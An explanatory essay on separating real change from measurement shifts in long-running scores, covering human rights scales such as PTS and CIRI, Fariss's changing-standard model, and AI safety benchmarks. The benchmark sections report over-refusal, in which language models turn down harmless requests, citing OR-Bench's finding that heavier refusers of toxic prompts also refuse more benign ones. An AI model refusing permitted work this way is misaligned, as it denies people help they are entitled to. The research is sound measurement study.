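# Separating real change from changes in measurement and reporting in scores tracked over time

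## How a score can move when the thing it measures does not

Political scientists score how governments treat the people under their control, and AI researchers score how language models, the systems behind chatbots, respond to dangerous requests. Researchers in both fields follow the scores for years and draw conclusions from the trend, but they can't directly observe the quantity they care about, such as a state's respect for human rights or a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Statisticians call such a quantity a latent trait. They estimate it from items, which are things that someone can score one at a time, such as a test question or one coded variable in a human rights dataset.

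A score may move because the trait it measures changed or because of a measurement shift, which is any change in the items, raters, test conditions or reporting that moves the score while the trait stays the same. The two look alike on a chart, so telling them apart requires knowing how the score was produced. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI, treats such evaluation as a social science measurement problem, in which the concepts are abstract and contested and someone has to turn a loose idea into a definition, then an instrument, then a measurement. Human rights researchers have been doing this since the early 1980s, so they have had longer to find out what goes wrong.

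### From abuse to a coded score

The main human rights scales cover physical integrity rights, which protect people from torture, killing outside the law, disappearance and political imprisonment. Governments tend to hide such acts. Monitors, chiefly Amnesty International and the US State Department, collect and check what allegations they can and publish a report on each country every year. Academics read the reports and convert them into scores. Arnon, Haschke and Park (2022), in *The Right Accounting of Wrongs*, divide this process into a monitoring and reporting stage and a coding stage, and note that bias can enter at either.

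The Political Terror Scale (PTS), the older of the two main scales, runs from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning worse conduct. At level 1, people live under a secure rule of law and torture is rare. At level 3, political imprisonment is extensive, and political murder and brutality may be common. At level 4, murder, disappearance and torture are common but mostly affect people involved in politics, and at level 5 the terror extends to everyone. According to *The Political Terror Scale (PTS)* (Wood and Gibney, 2010), a group at Purdue University started the scale with 59 countries. It now covers about 200 countries and territories.

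*The Political Terror Scale (PTS) Codebook* (Haschke, 2025) describes how countries are scored. Each country can have three scores a year, one from each of the Amnesty, State Department and Human Rights Watch reports. At least two coders read each report separately and agree about 80% of the time. They discuss their disagreements, and a third coder breaks any remaining tie. Coders may use only what the report contains, even if they know more about the country, and they give a 2 to a country that seems to fall between a 2 and a 3. This last rule probably favours countries with vague reports, since vagueness leaves more room for doubt.

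The other scale, the CIRI index, is named after the political scientists David Cingranelli and David Richards. It runs the opposite way, from 0 (worst) to 8 (best). Coders give each of the four physical integrity rights a 0 for frequent violations, a 1 for occasional ones or a 2 for none, then add the four scores. CIRI's data cover 1981 to 2011, and a successor project, CIRIGHTS, continues them.

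CIRI's torture score can change even if the amount of torture stays the same. As Wood and Gibney describe the rule, one to 49 cases in a year count as occasional (a score of 1) and 50 or more as frequent (a score of 0). Suppose that a country's police torture 60 people in each of two years. Monitors document 40 of the cases in the first year and, with better contacts, 55 in the second. The score falls from 1 to 0, although the police tortured as many people as before. In practice the reports seldom give an exact count, and coders then go by adjectives such as "widespread" or "systematic", so a change in a report writer's vocabulary could also change the score. QoG's *Variable*, a catalogue entry from the Quality of Government Institute in Gothenburg, labels the top score "Not practiced / Unreported", so a country with no torture gets the same score as one where nobody found any.

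Shifts can enter this chain at several points:

- **What monitors look for.** State agents in Guatemala frequently made opponents disappear during the 1960s and 1970s, but Amnesty did not document the practice until 1976, because disappearances were not at first among its concerns. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, gives this example.
- **How much they write.** The torture section of the State Department's Guatemala report grew from 329 words in 1981 to 562 in 1991 and 3,669 in 2001. CIRI's torture score went from frequent to some and back to frequent. Fariss's point is that the last step could reflect the longer text, and nothing in the score itself settles the matter. Reports can shrink as well: the State Department cut back the types of abuse it covers in 2025, as Axios reported in *State Department releases scaled-back human rights reports* (2025).
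- **The coding rules.** CIRIGHTS researchers have updated their scoring guidelines as international law and the contents of the reports changed, and have corrected old scores along the way. Mark, Filippov and Cingranelli (2024), in *CIRIGHTS*, say openly that some of their scores differ from CIRI's for this reason. The PTS team, by contrast, has kept its rules since the early 1980s, according to Arnon and colleagues.
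- **The thing that carries the name.** Up to 2015 the PTS score for Israel took in Israeli abuses in the Occupied Territories, and from 2016 it leaves them out. In Political Terror Scale's *Boundaries, Borders, and Front Lines* the team warns that the two series are not comparable. The difference is not small: for 2024 the team coded the territories separately, and they came out a full level worse than Israel on all three sources.

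In the same post, the Political Terror Scale (PTS) team corrects a common misreading: "we assign scores to reports and not to countries." A score of 1 means that the monitor reported no abuse, though some may have taken place. Scores also differ by monitor. In the PTS release for 2024, 32.8% of State Department reports are at level 1, compared with 20.9% of Amnesty's and 6.7% of Human Rights Watch's. Differences in coverage probably explain part of that gap, since the State Department reported on 198 places and Human Rights Watch on 104.

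### From a model's answer to a published rate

An AI safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts and a rule for deciding whether each answer counts as safe. Researchers send the prompts to a model, a judge (a person, a simple rule or another AI model) marks the answers, and someone publishes the share that passed or failed. The published figure therefore depends on the prompts and the judge as well as on the model's behaviour.

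*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is a standard example of a test for harmful requests. It covers 510 behaviours that most people would not want a public model to exhibit, from cybercrime to help with chemical weapons. Of these, 400 involve text alone and 110 include images. Testers attack the model with prompts meant to draw out each behaviour, and a classifier, a program that sorts answers into categories, marks each attempt 1 if the model went along and 0 if it did not. The average of those marks is the attack success rate, and a lower rate is safer.

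A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on HarmBench but be useless. Researchers therefore also test for over-refusal, which is when a model turns down a request that has a safe and sensible answer. For example, a model should answer a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods in order to watch for them. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built 80,000 such prompts by having one language model write harmful requests and then rewrite them into harmless ones that still look suspicious. A panel of three other models voted on which prompts were benign. Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found that those that refused more of the toxic prompts also refused more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. A rising score on a harmful-request test can therefore mean that a model has become better at recognizing harm, or that it now refuses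 more requests of every kind.

Test items can become too easy for newer models. *XSTest* (2023), an earlier over-refusal test, has 250 hand-written prompts, and by 2024 Cui and colleagues found that a model such as Llama-3-70b answered nearly all of them properly. They responded by including in their own test, *OR-Bench*, a harder subset of about 1,000 prompts, chosen because several of the largest or newest models had refused them. The subset is therefore informative about models of that time, but "the OR-Bench rate" could now refer to the rate on the full set or the quite different rate on the subset.

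A change in test conditions can change a score even when the model stays the same. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the maximum answer length could by itself change the attack success rate by up to 30%, at least under older scoring methods that searched the answer for set phrases. Earlier papers had used different lengths, and Mazeika and colleagues considered comparisons between them effectively meaningless. They fixed the limit at 512 tokens (word fragments) and devised a metric less sensitive to it. Two years later, in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran HarmBench and seven other benchmarks with a limit of 1,024. The newer metric should have stabilized by 512 tokens, so this difference may be harmless. However, their HarmBench results are also based on 296 items, while the original benchmark has 510.

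Changes to the judge can also move a score. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports swings of up to 24 percentage points from rewording the judge's instructions alone. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) identifies the policy for disputed answers as another factor, besides the model, that shapes a safety score.

### A model of how items respond

Researchers in both fields use item response models, which came out of educational testing, to reason about this. In these models, whether a test-taker passes an item depends on how far their latent trait lies above or below the item's threshold. The threshold, usually called difficulty for a test question, is the level at which the score changes from one value to the next. Items also differ in discrimination, or how sharply the result responds to the trait. Strong test-takers sometimes fail a low-discrimination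 item, and weak ones sometimes pass it.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues apply this to safety benchmarks by treating models as test-takers, prompts as items and safe responses as correct answers. Their formula is

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the latent trait, b the item's threshold and a its discrimination. The symbol σ stands for the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shape that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at x = 0. A few values give the feel of it:

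| θ − b | P(pass) with a = 1 | P(pass) with a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% |

The second column of percentages is there because real items differ in discrimination, by roughly a factor of ten within every benchmark that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues examined.

A measurement shift changes the pass rate while θ stays the same. For example, a model with θ = 1 passes an item with b = 0 and a = 1 73% of the time. If someone replaces that item with one where b = 1, the pass rate drops to 50%, though the model is exactly as safe as before. A model can also improve with almost no change in its score. If it starts 4 units above the threshold, a one-unit improvement raises its pass rate only from 98% to 99%. XSTest has this problem, since real differences between models barely affect their scores once most models are far above the thresholds.

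Human rights scores need a small extension because a CIRI item takes three values. Each item has two thresholds, one between 0 and 1 and another between 1 and 2, and a country in a given year takes the place of the test-taker. Suppose the thresholds are at −1 and 1, a = 1, and the country's respect for rights is at θ = 0. It scores at least 1 with probability 73% and scores 2 with probability 27%, for an average of 1.0. If monitors become stricter and both thresholds rise by one unit while θ stays at 0, those probabilities fall to 50% and 12%, and the average falls to about 0.6. If all four CIRI items behaved this way, the country's expected total on the 8-point index would drop from 4 to about 2.5. These numbers are invented, but a fall that large would look like a serious deterioration.

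### The flat line

When Fariss plotted the yearly world averages of the PTS and the CIRI index from 1976 to 2010, both were close to flat. The averages ought to have improved, because over the same decades human rights norms spread, electoral democracy became more common, and public and private monitors got better at their work. Arnon and colleagues add that the share of people escaping poverty rose markedly, and that earlier research had tied both democracy and economic development to better human rights conditions.

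Some scholars, including Cingranelli and Richards, have taken the scores more or less at face value and concluded that practices improved little, if at all. Fariss argued that practices had improved while monitors applied an increasingly strict standard, so the two changes cancelled out in the average scores. The answer mattered because hundreds of studies had by then relied on these scores, including studies of whether governments keep the human rights treaties they sign.

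## Why something must be held fixed

Fariss explains the flat averages by saying that conduct improved while monitoring became stricter, and the two effects cancelled out. A simpler explanation is that not much changed. Both explanations can predict the same scores, so more scores of the same kind won't show which is right.

### Two histories, one set of scores

Take a single yes-or-no item with a discrimination of 1. In year 1 a country's respect for human rights is at θ = 0 and the item's threshold is at b = 0, which gives the country a 50% chance of passing. By year 2, any of the following might have happened:

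| Change by year 2 | θ | b | P(pass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct and standards both stay the same | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Conduct improves by one unit, standards become stricter by one unit | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Conduct worsens by one unit, standards become laxer by one unit | −1 | −1 | 50% |

An analyst who sees only the pass rates can't choose between these rows. Data from more countries like this one would reduce the statistical uncertainty in the pass rate, but wouldn't help the analyst choose, because every row predicts the same rate. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that several answers fit the data and the model's assumptions equally well.

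Adding more items doesn't help either, as long as the standards for all of them can move. To see why, it is easiest to use the form of the model that human rights researchers use. For country i, year t and item j, the chance of scoring at or below a given category depends on

α(t,j) − β(j)θ(i,t)

Here β(j) is the item's discrimination, and α(t,j) sets its threshold, which lies at α(t,j)/β(j). The t in α(t,j) means that the standard may differ from year to year. Now pick any number c(t) for each year. Add it to every country's θ in that year, and add β(j)c(t) to every item's α:

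[α(t,j) + β(j)c(t)] − β(j)[θ(i,t) + c(t)] = α(t,j) − β(j)θ(i,t)

The added terms cancel, so every predicted score stays the same. Since c(t) can differ each year, an analyst could draw any line for the world average, whether rising, falling or zigzag, and find thresholds that make it fit the data as well as any other line.

c(t) is multiplied by β(j) because α has to move further for items with a higher discrimination. Fariss illustrates this in the *Supplementary Appendix* to *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time* (2019) with three items whose 50% points are all two units above the middle of the scale. Their discriminations are 1, 3 and 9, so their α values must be of size 2, 6 and 18.

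An analyst can still compare two countries in the same year, because c(t) is the same for both and drops out of the difference. Suppose that country A is 1.5 units ahead of country B in 1990 and only 0.5 units ahead in 2010. Then B has closed the gap by one unit, whatever c(t) is. But both countries may have improved, or both may have become worse, and an analyst can't tell which from the scores. Similarly, an analyst can find out that the standard for torture tightened more than the standard for political imprisonment, but not whether standards as a whole tightened. An analyst can therefore rank countries within a year, or AI models on one version of a test, without knowing whether the whole group is getting better.

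Even the claim that B caught up depends on the discriminations staying the same. *Collinearity of predictors in regressions*, a page in the manual for the statistical programming language Stan, explains that multiplying every discrimination by some number and dividing every ability and difficulty by it also leaves the predictions unchanged. If discriminations could change freely each year, nobody could tell whether countries had become more alike or the items had become worse at telling them apart. This is probably a good reason to write β(j) without a t, although doing so assumes that discriminations don't change over time.

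### What the software does when nothing is fixed

An analyst who lets every threshold vary will still get a trend from the computer. Researchers usually fit these models with Bayesian methods, giving each unknown quantity a prior, which is a distribution of plausible values chosen before looking at the data. When many answers fit the data equally well, the priors determine which one the analyst gets.

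Stan's manual page *Item-response theory models* explains that, in a model of a school exam, adding the same amount to every student's ability and every question's difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Priors centred on zero single out one solution. So does setting one student's ability to zero and measuring all the others relative to that student. Someone has to choose where zero is, as mapmakers do for altitude, and for a single exam the choice is harmless.

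Over several years, the same convention becomes an assumption about the world. An analyst who sets Sweden to zero in every year assumes that Sweden never changed, while centring the average of all countries on zero in every year assumes that the world average never changed, even though whether it did is in dispute.

A small calculation shows how much the priors can matter. Suppose that a country's pass rate on one item rises from 50% to 73%, and that the analyst knows both rates exactly. With a discrimination of 1, this means that θ − b went from 0 to 1. The analyst gives θ and b in the second year normal priors centred on zero, with standard deviations s and S. The most probable value of θ is then s²/(s² + S²), and the threshold accounts for the rest:

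| Prior width for conduct (s) | Prior width for the threshold (S) | Estimated improvement in conduct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.96 |

The scores are identical in all three rows. Nearly all of the rise looks like a laxer standard when the prior on conduct is narrow, and like better conduct when the prior on the threshold is narrow. Real datasets usually have many more countries than items, and each country's prior pulls the average for conduct toward zero. With 30 countries, five items of equal discrimination and equally wide priors, the estimated improvement in the average would be only about 0.14.

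Priors can matter a good deal even for an ordinary exam. The same page in the manual describes a simulated test with 400 students, 100 questions and a quarter of the answers missing. The estimates were still fairly sensitive to the width of the priors.

Using each country's past can help with this problem if the standard jumps, but not much if it tightens a little every year. In a dynamic model, the prior for a country's conduct this year is centred on its conduct last year, on the reasonable assumption that most governments change slowly. If every country's score drops in the year when coders adopt new rules, the rules are a better explanation than a sudden worldwide turn to torture. But if all the thresholds are free to change, this prior favours whichever history has the least change in conduct, so it tends to flatten the trend.

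The assumption that a trait changes slowly can also be wrong. In *Exploring the Dynamics of Latent Variable Models*, Reuning, Kenwick and Fariss (2019) found that dynamic models give biased estimates when the trait changes quickly, because they smooth it over time. They proposed a more robust version that allows for sudden jumps and applied it to democracy scores, where it gave more precise estimates of events such as the imposition of martial law in the Philippines. But a model that handles sudden changes in conduct well still needs some way to distinguish them from changes in the standard used to score it.

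### A test with artificial data

Artificial data are useful here because the analyst knows the right answer. In the 2019 reply to critics, Fariss simulated five yes-or-no items for 30 units (representing countries) over 10 periods, which makes 1,500 scores. The true average of the latent trait rose from −2 to 2, a very large improvement. For an average country and an item with b = 0 and a = 1, that would raise the chance of passing from 12% to 88%.

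Fariss then fitted six models to these data, holding the thresholds of five, four, three, two, one or no items fixed over time and letting the rest vary. Every model with at least one fixed item recovered the rise. The model with none reset the average to zero in every period, so a large improvement came out as a flat line.

In the human rights debate, Cingranelli and Filippov (2018) let the thresholds of all items vary in one of their models in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* A flat line from such a model is not evidence that nothing improved, because the line would probably be flat even if practices had improved.

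Holding one item out of five fixed is enough. If α(t,1) has to be the same in every year, then β(1)c(t) has to be zero, so c(t) has to be zero unless the item has no discrimination. When c(t) is zero, the thresholds of the other four items can vary freely, because the analyst can measure them against the trait. Researchers call such a fixed point an anchor, meaning something they assume works the same way at two dates so that they can compare the dates.

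But an anchor can be too weak to help much. If its discrimination is only 0.1, a full unit of improvement raises the pass rate from 50% to about 52%, which takes a lot of data to distinguish from chance. An item that nearly every country passes has a similar problem, even if its discrimination is high.

There is a more important limit to what the simulation can tell us. The items that Fariss held fixed really were constant, because Fariss had made them so. The simulation therefore shows that a model needs an anchor, and it can't show that any particular anchor in real data is sound. If the anchor moves, the error goes straight into the trend:

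estimated change in the trait = true change − change in the anchor's threshold

If the true rise is 4 units, as in the simulation, and the single anchor becomes 3 units stricter, the model will estimate a rise of 1. If the anchor instead becomes 2 units laxer, the model will estimate a rise of 6. The model fits just as well in either case, so the analyst can't detect the error from the fit.

With two or more anchors, you can partly check whether they stayed fixed. If only one becomes stricter, a model that holds them all fixed will fit badly. But if they all become stricter by the same amount, the model will still fit well and the trend will be wrong.

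### Measurement invariance

Psychologists ran into the same problem when they compared test scores between groups of people. They say that a test has measurement invariance if people with the same level of the latent trait have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. The groups can also be people tested in different years. Researchers usually check for invariance in steps, each of which permits a further kind of comparison:

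| What has to be the same | What it permits |
|---|---|
| Structure: the same items reflect the same traits | Treating the scores as measures of the same things |
| Discriminations | Comparing how far apart people are within each group |
| Thresholds | Comparing the averages of the groups |

Only the last step lets a researcher say that one group or year is higher than another. Factor analysis, a close relative of the item response model, treats a score as an intercept plus a loading times the trait. The loading corresponds to discrimination and the intercept to the threshold. Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, warned that many people thought they could stop a step earlier, at equal loadings.

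In an invented example, a subtest has a loading of 5 in two groups, but its intercept is 50 in the first group and 47 in the second. A person with an ability of 1 scores 55 in the first group and 52 in the second. A researcher who compares only the loadings will find no difference, even though everyone in the second group scores three points lower than people of equal ability in the first. Wicherts and Dolan propose also testing whether the intercepts are equal.

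The best-known case over time is the Flynn effect, the large rise in IQ scores from one generation to the next. People could have become more intelligent, or the tests could have worked differently for later generations. In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) examined five tests. They used original Dutch data from an adult intelligence test (1967 to 1999), an aptitude test (1984 to 1995) and a children's test (1982 to 1993), and reanalysed data from two earlier studies.

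They found that measurement invariance between the generations was untenable. Some subtests had a uniform bias, meaning people from one generation scored higher on them than equally able people from the other, by the same amount at every level of ability. So changes in the traits that the tests were meant to measure can't fully explain the gains. Ability may still have risen, but by an amount that differs from the gain in raw scores.

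When only some items fail the invariance test, researchers often settle for partial invariance, letting the thresholds of the suspicious items differ between the dates and holding the rest fixed. Suppose a test has ten subtests that reflect ability equally well. Nine of them go up by 3 points and the tenth by 8. A rise in ability alone would have raised all ten by the same amount, so something else must have changed. The natural reading is that ability accounts for 3 points and the tenth subtest became 5 points easier.

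Another reading fits the scores equally well, in which ability accounts for 8 points, the tenth subtest stayed the same, and the other nine became 5 points harder. Most people would prefer the first reading because it requires only one subtest to have changed. That seems sensible, but it depends on a judgement about how tests are likely to change, which can't be made from the scores alone.

For the same reason, a test for invariance can only detect items that move relative to each other. If every threshold shifts by the same c(t) from the algebra above, the result looks exactly like a change in the trait, and the data pass the test. For a varied set of IQ subtests, such a uniform shift would arguably be quite a coincidence. That argument is much weaker for human rights scores, because Fariss's main claim is that monitors became stricter across the board. It is also weaker for AI safety benchmarks,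 where replacing the judge can shift the results for every prompt at once.

### What can serve as an anchor

An analyst can hold fixed thresholds or any other part of the process, if there is good reason to think it stayed the same. There are roughly four other candidates: test-takers, documents, raters and items.

A test-taker is a good anchor if it can take both the old test and the new one without changing in between. Giving one θ the same value at both dates forces c(t) to be zero, just as a fixed item does. In AI research, anyone who downloaded Llama-3-70b in 2024 can run the same file today, and if it does worse on a new version of a test under the same settings, the test must have become harder. This works less well for a model available only through a company's servers, since the company may update it without changing its name. Human rights researchers lack even this option, because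 today's monitors cannot observe Guatemala as it was in 1981.

Researchers can still go back to what monitors wrote at the time. If coders rescore a 1981 report under today's rules and the score changes, the change comes from the coding, because the document is the same. AI researchers can do the same by saving a model's answers and giving them to a new judge. But rescoring can't show whether the report described the country fairly. A stricter monitor would have written a different report, perhaps including abuses that rescoring the old one can't uncover.

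Raters can serve as anchors if the same person or the same AI model judges material from both dates. People are a doubtful choice because their standards may shift over a long career without their noticing. An AI judge with fixed weights and instructions is more dependable, although it might still make more mistakes on newer models whose answers look different from those it was built to judge. Like a document, a rater can keep only the coding stage constant. The Political Terror Scale has kept its coding rules for decades, but those rules can't keep the standards behind the State Department reports it uses from changing.

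That leaves items, which Fariss held fixed in the simulation. Testers often put the results of two exams on one scale, which they call linking, by repeating some old questions in the new exam or by using test-takers who sat both. But a repeated item's threshold can change even if its wording stays the same. For example, an AI developer might train a new model on a published safety prompt, and the model would then pass that prompt without having become safer in general. In human rights data, the wording of an item matters less than how thoroughly people look for the abuse. A good item to hold fixed would therefore be a kind of abuse that people were about as likely to discover and record in 1950 as in 2010, or one whose records researchers correct when new evidence turns up.

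## The model that lets human rights standards change

Fariss's 2014 model combines five datasets of mass killings and similar events with eight scores that researchers had coded from annual human rights reports. The thresholds for the event datasets stay fixed, while those for the report-based scores can move from year to year. In the resulting estimates, respect for human rights worsens from 1949 until the 1970s and then improves, even though the averages of the main report-based scales stay close to flat.

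Fariss begins with how monitors work because treating the two groups differently would be arbitrary without a reason to think the reports had become stricter.

### Why monitors might have become stricter

Monitors hold governments to a set of expectations that Fariss calls the "standard of accountability". He theorizes that this standard rises because monitors look harder for abuse, look in more places, and classify more acts as abuse.

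The State Department's reports on Guatemala suggest that monitors looked harder for abuses over time. Between 1981 and 2001, the torture section grew about elevenfold and the whole report about eightfold, from 3,930 words to 32,064. The later reports also give more detail about which agencies committed abuses and which groups suffered them.

Monitors can look in more places because they have more help. Amnesty and the State Department both rely on information from other organizations, which have become more numerous and effective, especially since the end of the Cold War. These organizations can give monitors better access to witnesses, victims and prisons.

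Definitions have widened as well. In *Selmouni v. France* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights said that acts it had once classified as "inhuman and degrading treatment" might count as torture in future. Amnesty did not report killings outside prisons in its early years because it focused on political prisoners. Monitors today also cover police brutality.

Fariss also thinks that monitors judge a "good" record by what is normal at the time, and that they keep pressing for reform after a government has stopped the worst abuses. This would help explain why the average is so flat. If monitors expect more as conduct improves, the higher standards would roughly offset the better conduct in the scores. It would be quite a coincidence for the two to cancel out over three decades if they had changed for unrelated reasons.

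Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink had described part of this in 1998 as an "information paradox," in which campaigners who bring more abuses to light can make it look as if abuse is increasing. *Information Effects and Human Rights Data* (Clark and Sikkink 2013) applied the idea to the PTS and CIRI. A draft of that article (Clark and Sikkink 2010) compared Latin American countries' scores with the length of the reports behind them, and with the deaths and disappearances that truth commissions had documented in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Guatemala and Peru.

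Clark and Sikkink found mild to moderate effects. Report length was correlated with the scores even after they controlled for the level of abuse. In Brazil, widespread police abuse in later years received scores about as bad as the large-scale killings and disappearances of earlier years, so someone looking only at the scores would think little had changed. Richards, one of the founders of CIRI, disputed how they related word counts to coding, and they replied in *Response to David L. Richards* (2016). Word counts are a crude measure, and other researchers have since tested the theory on the text of the reports.

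Clark and Sikkink also found that scores tend to stay at the worst level once they reach it. For example, CIRI gives a 0 for 50 or more disappearances a year, so a government that cuts them from 5,000 to 500 gets the same score in both years. The scale hides a real improvement here even though no standard has changed. Clark and Sikkink thought the scales might hide the most improvement in countries such as Argentina and Chile, where the early repression was severe.

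Governments also adapt to monitoring. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen and colleagues, 2025) models a government that can, with effort, hide its repression, for example by using torture that leaves no marks. When hiding becomes easier, visible repression may fall while total repression rises. If monitors get better at detecting repression faster than governments get better at hiding it, visible repression may rise while the total falls, which is close to what Fariss describes.

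The balance can differ from country to country. In Titova and colleagues' estimates for Russia from 2020 to 2025, visible repression rises while total repression stays close to its maximum. Fariss's model can't capture such differences because an item has the same thresholds for every country in a given year. If one government became better at hiding torture, its conduct would seem to have improved.

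### Report scores and event records

Four of the eight report-based items are the CIRI scores, which cover 1981 to 2010. Two are PTS scores for 1976 to 2010, one based on Amnesty reports and the other on State Department reports. The last two measure only torture. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway coded one of them from State Department reports for 1985 to 1999. The other, the Ill-Treatment and Torture dataset (ITT), draws on Amnesty's annual reports, press releases and urgent alerts for 1995 to 2005. Fariss calls all eight standards-based data. For each of them, monitors wrote the underlying reports at the time and did not revise them later.

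The other five items are event-based data, which researchers compile from many sources and update as evidence appears:

| What the item records | Years |
|---|---|
| Massive repressive events | 1946–1988 |
| Political executions | 1948–1982 |
| Genocide and democide (mass killing by governments) | 1949–1987 |
| Genocide and politicide (attempts to destroy a political group) | 1956–2010 |
| Government killing of more than 25 non-combatants | 1989–2010 |

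Each of these is a yes-or-no item that records whether a country had such an event in a given year. Some of the original datasets also contain counts, but Fariss left them out because other researchers doubted that event counts were comparable across countries. With all 13 items, the model produces estimates for 9,267 country-years (one country in one year) from 1949 to 2010. A country-year with missing items still gets an estimate, though a less certain one.

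No report-based item in the table starts before 1976, so the estimates for the first 27 years rest almost entirely on the event-based items. Of the five event-based items, only genocide and politicide covers both 1988 and 1989. The other four either end by 1988 or begin in 1989, so the link between the older and newer records in those years depends heavily on that one series.

Fariss held the event-based items fixed mainly because their compilers go back and correct them. Titova and colleagues recount that in Guatemala, the details of many killings and disappearances came out only years later, through a UN-mandated commission and secret police files that a human rights organization had found. Researchers can add such evidence to a record of events in 1982, but the State Department's report on that year stays unchanged. Compilers also check sources against one another, and they look for large-scale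 killing, which is easier to identify than torture in a police cell.

The two groups are not entirely separate, because the compilers of the two series that run to 2010 also use Amnesty reports as secondary sources. Fariss also accepts that better access has probably made event records more accurate over time. If compilers have missed more killings from the 1950s than from recent years, the early years look better than they were and the model understates the improvement. Recent killings that are not yet known would have the opposite effect.

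### How the model works

The model gives the probability that country i receives score k on item j in year t. For a report-based item, it is

P(y = k) = F(α(t,j,k) − β(j)θ(i,t)) − F(α(t,j,k−1) − β(j)θ(i,t))

Here θ and β mean the same as before, and F is the logistic curve. Each α sets the threshold between one score and the next. The first term is the chance of scoring k or lower and the second is the chance of scoring below k, so the difference is the chance of scoring exactly k. For the lowest score the second term is 0, and for the highest score the first term is 1. Statisticians call this an ordered logit.

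For an event-based item, the formula is the same except that α has no t, so the item's threshold can't change over time. In the constant-standard model, which Fariss used for comparison, no α has a t. The two models use the same 13 items but treat the report-based ones differently through their thresholds. Both models estimate each item's discrimination (its weight) from the data. Fariss stressed this in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time* (2019), in reply to the charge that the 2014 model gave mass killings a heavy weight.

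The priors, or starting assumptions, are:

| Quantity | Prior in the first year | Prior in later years |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct, θ(i,t) | N(0, 1) | N(θ(i,t−1), s) |
| Thresholds of report-based items, α(t,j,k) | N(0, 4) | N(α(t−1,j,k), 4) |
| Thresholds of event-based items, α(j,k) | N(0, 4) | the same threshold in all years |

N(m, v) is a normal distribution centred at m, with a spread that depends on v. The model therefore centres a country's conduct each year on its value from the year before. Fariss allowed s to range from 0 to 1, and the estimates of s were below 0.05, so conduct changes little from year to year compared with the differences between countries. The thresholds can move much more freely, although those of a single item have to stay in order. These priors probably flatten the trend in conduct if they affect it at all, so the improvement in estimated conduct has to come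 from the data.

The prior for the discriminations, Gamma(4, 3), allows only positive values. It reflects a belief that all 13 items measure the same thing in the same direction, and without it the model could reverse the scale. Fariss estimated all the unknowns together by simulation, drawing 100,000 sets of plausible values in each of two runs and discarding the first half of each run.

An invented example shows how the event records help to separate conduct from standards. Take CIRI's torture score, where 0 means frequent torture and 2 means none, and a yes-or-no item for mass killing with a fixed threshold at −3. All discriminations are 1. Between 1985 and 2005 the torture thresholds rise by one unit, so a country needs better conduct to get the same score:

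| Year and conduct | Torture thresholds | Scores 0 | Scores 1 | Scores 2 | Has a mass killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985, θ = 0 | −1 and 1 | 27% | 46% | 27% | 4.7% |
| 2005, θ = 1 | 0 and 2 | 27% | 46% | 27% | 1.8% |
| 2005, θ = 0 | 0 and 2 | 50% | 38% | 12% | 4.7% |

A country that improves by one unit has the same chance of each torture score in 2005 as in 1985, but its chance of a mass killing falls by more than half. An analyst who assumes constant standards has to explain both facts with one value of θ. No value fits both well, because the torture scores are consistent with no change in conduct, while the drop in killings is consistent with an improvement. If the torture thresholds can move, θ = 1 fits both. If conduct had stayed the same, as in the last row, the chance of a mass killing would not have changed.

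The PTS and Hathaway's scale instead give higher scores to worse conduct, so on these scales a falling threshold means a stricter standard.

The model also assumes that a single trait underlies all 13 items. If governments stopped mass killing but tortured as much as before, the estimates would show some improvement in general conduct and a stricter standard for torture. A further assumption, known as local independence, is that the items are unrelated once you know a country's θ. This fails if, for example, a government kills opponents to avoid having to imprison them. Fariss also estimated versions of both models that relax local independence between items in the same country and year, and the trends followed the same pattern.

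### What the estimates show

In the constant-standard model, the world average stays roughly flat. In the changing-standard model, it falls from 1949 until the late 1970s (the mid-1970s, according to Fariss's conclusion) and then rises through 2010. The gap between the two sets of estimates grows every year from 1976 to 2010, as one would expect if monitors gradually became stricter.

The thresholds became stricter for six of the eight report-based items: torture, killing and disappearance in CIRI, both PTS scores, and Hathaway's torture scale. By 2010, a country was much more likely to receive a CIRI score of "frequent torture" than a country with similar conduct had been a few decades earlier.

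The thresholds showed no trend for CIRI's political imprisonment score or the ITT data. Fariss plausibly explains the imprisonment result by noting that documenting political prisoners was Amnesty's original mission, so Amnesty had less room to become more thorough. The ITT result is harder to interpret because the data cover only 11 years and draw partly on Amnesty's urgent alerts, which the other scales don't use.

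The imprisonment result is probably some of the best evidence for the model. Fariss left that item's thresholds free to move, and they would presumably have moved if the model automatically produced stricter standards. Fariss also showed in the 2019 reply that the raw imprisonment scores improved over the period, so one score from the annual reports moved in the same direction as the event records. But governments may really have imprisoned fewer opponents while torturing as many people as before.

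Fariss also compared how well the two models fit, using the deviance information criterion (DIC). The DIC combines a measure of fit with a penalty for complexity, and lower values are better. It was 53,706 for the changing-standard model and 55,027 for the constant-standard model. Fariss describes the difference in the text as "several thousand", but it is 1,321. That is still large by a common rule of thumb, which treats a difference of more than 5 or 10 as substantial.

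As a second check, Fariss used each model to predict the original scores. For every country, year and item, he compared thousands of predictions from each model with the actual score, squared the errors and added them up. The changing-standard model was more accurate overall, and its advantage was largest for the event-based items. That fits the invented example above, where an analyst who assumes constant standards would expect too many mass killings in 2005.

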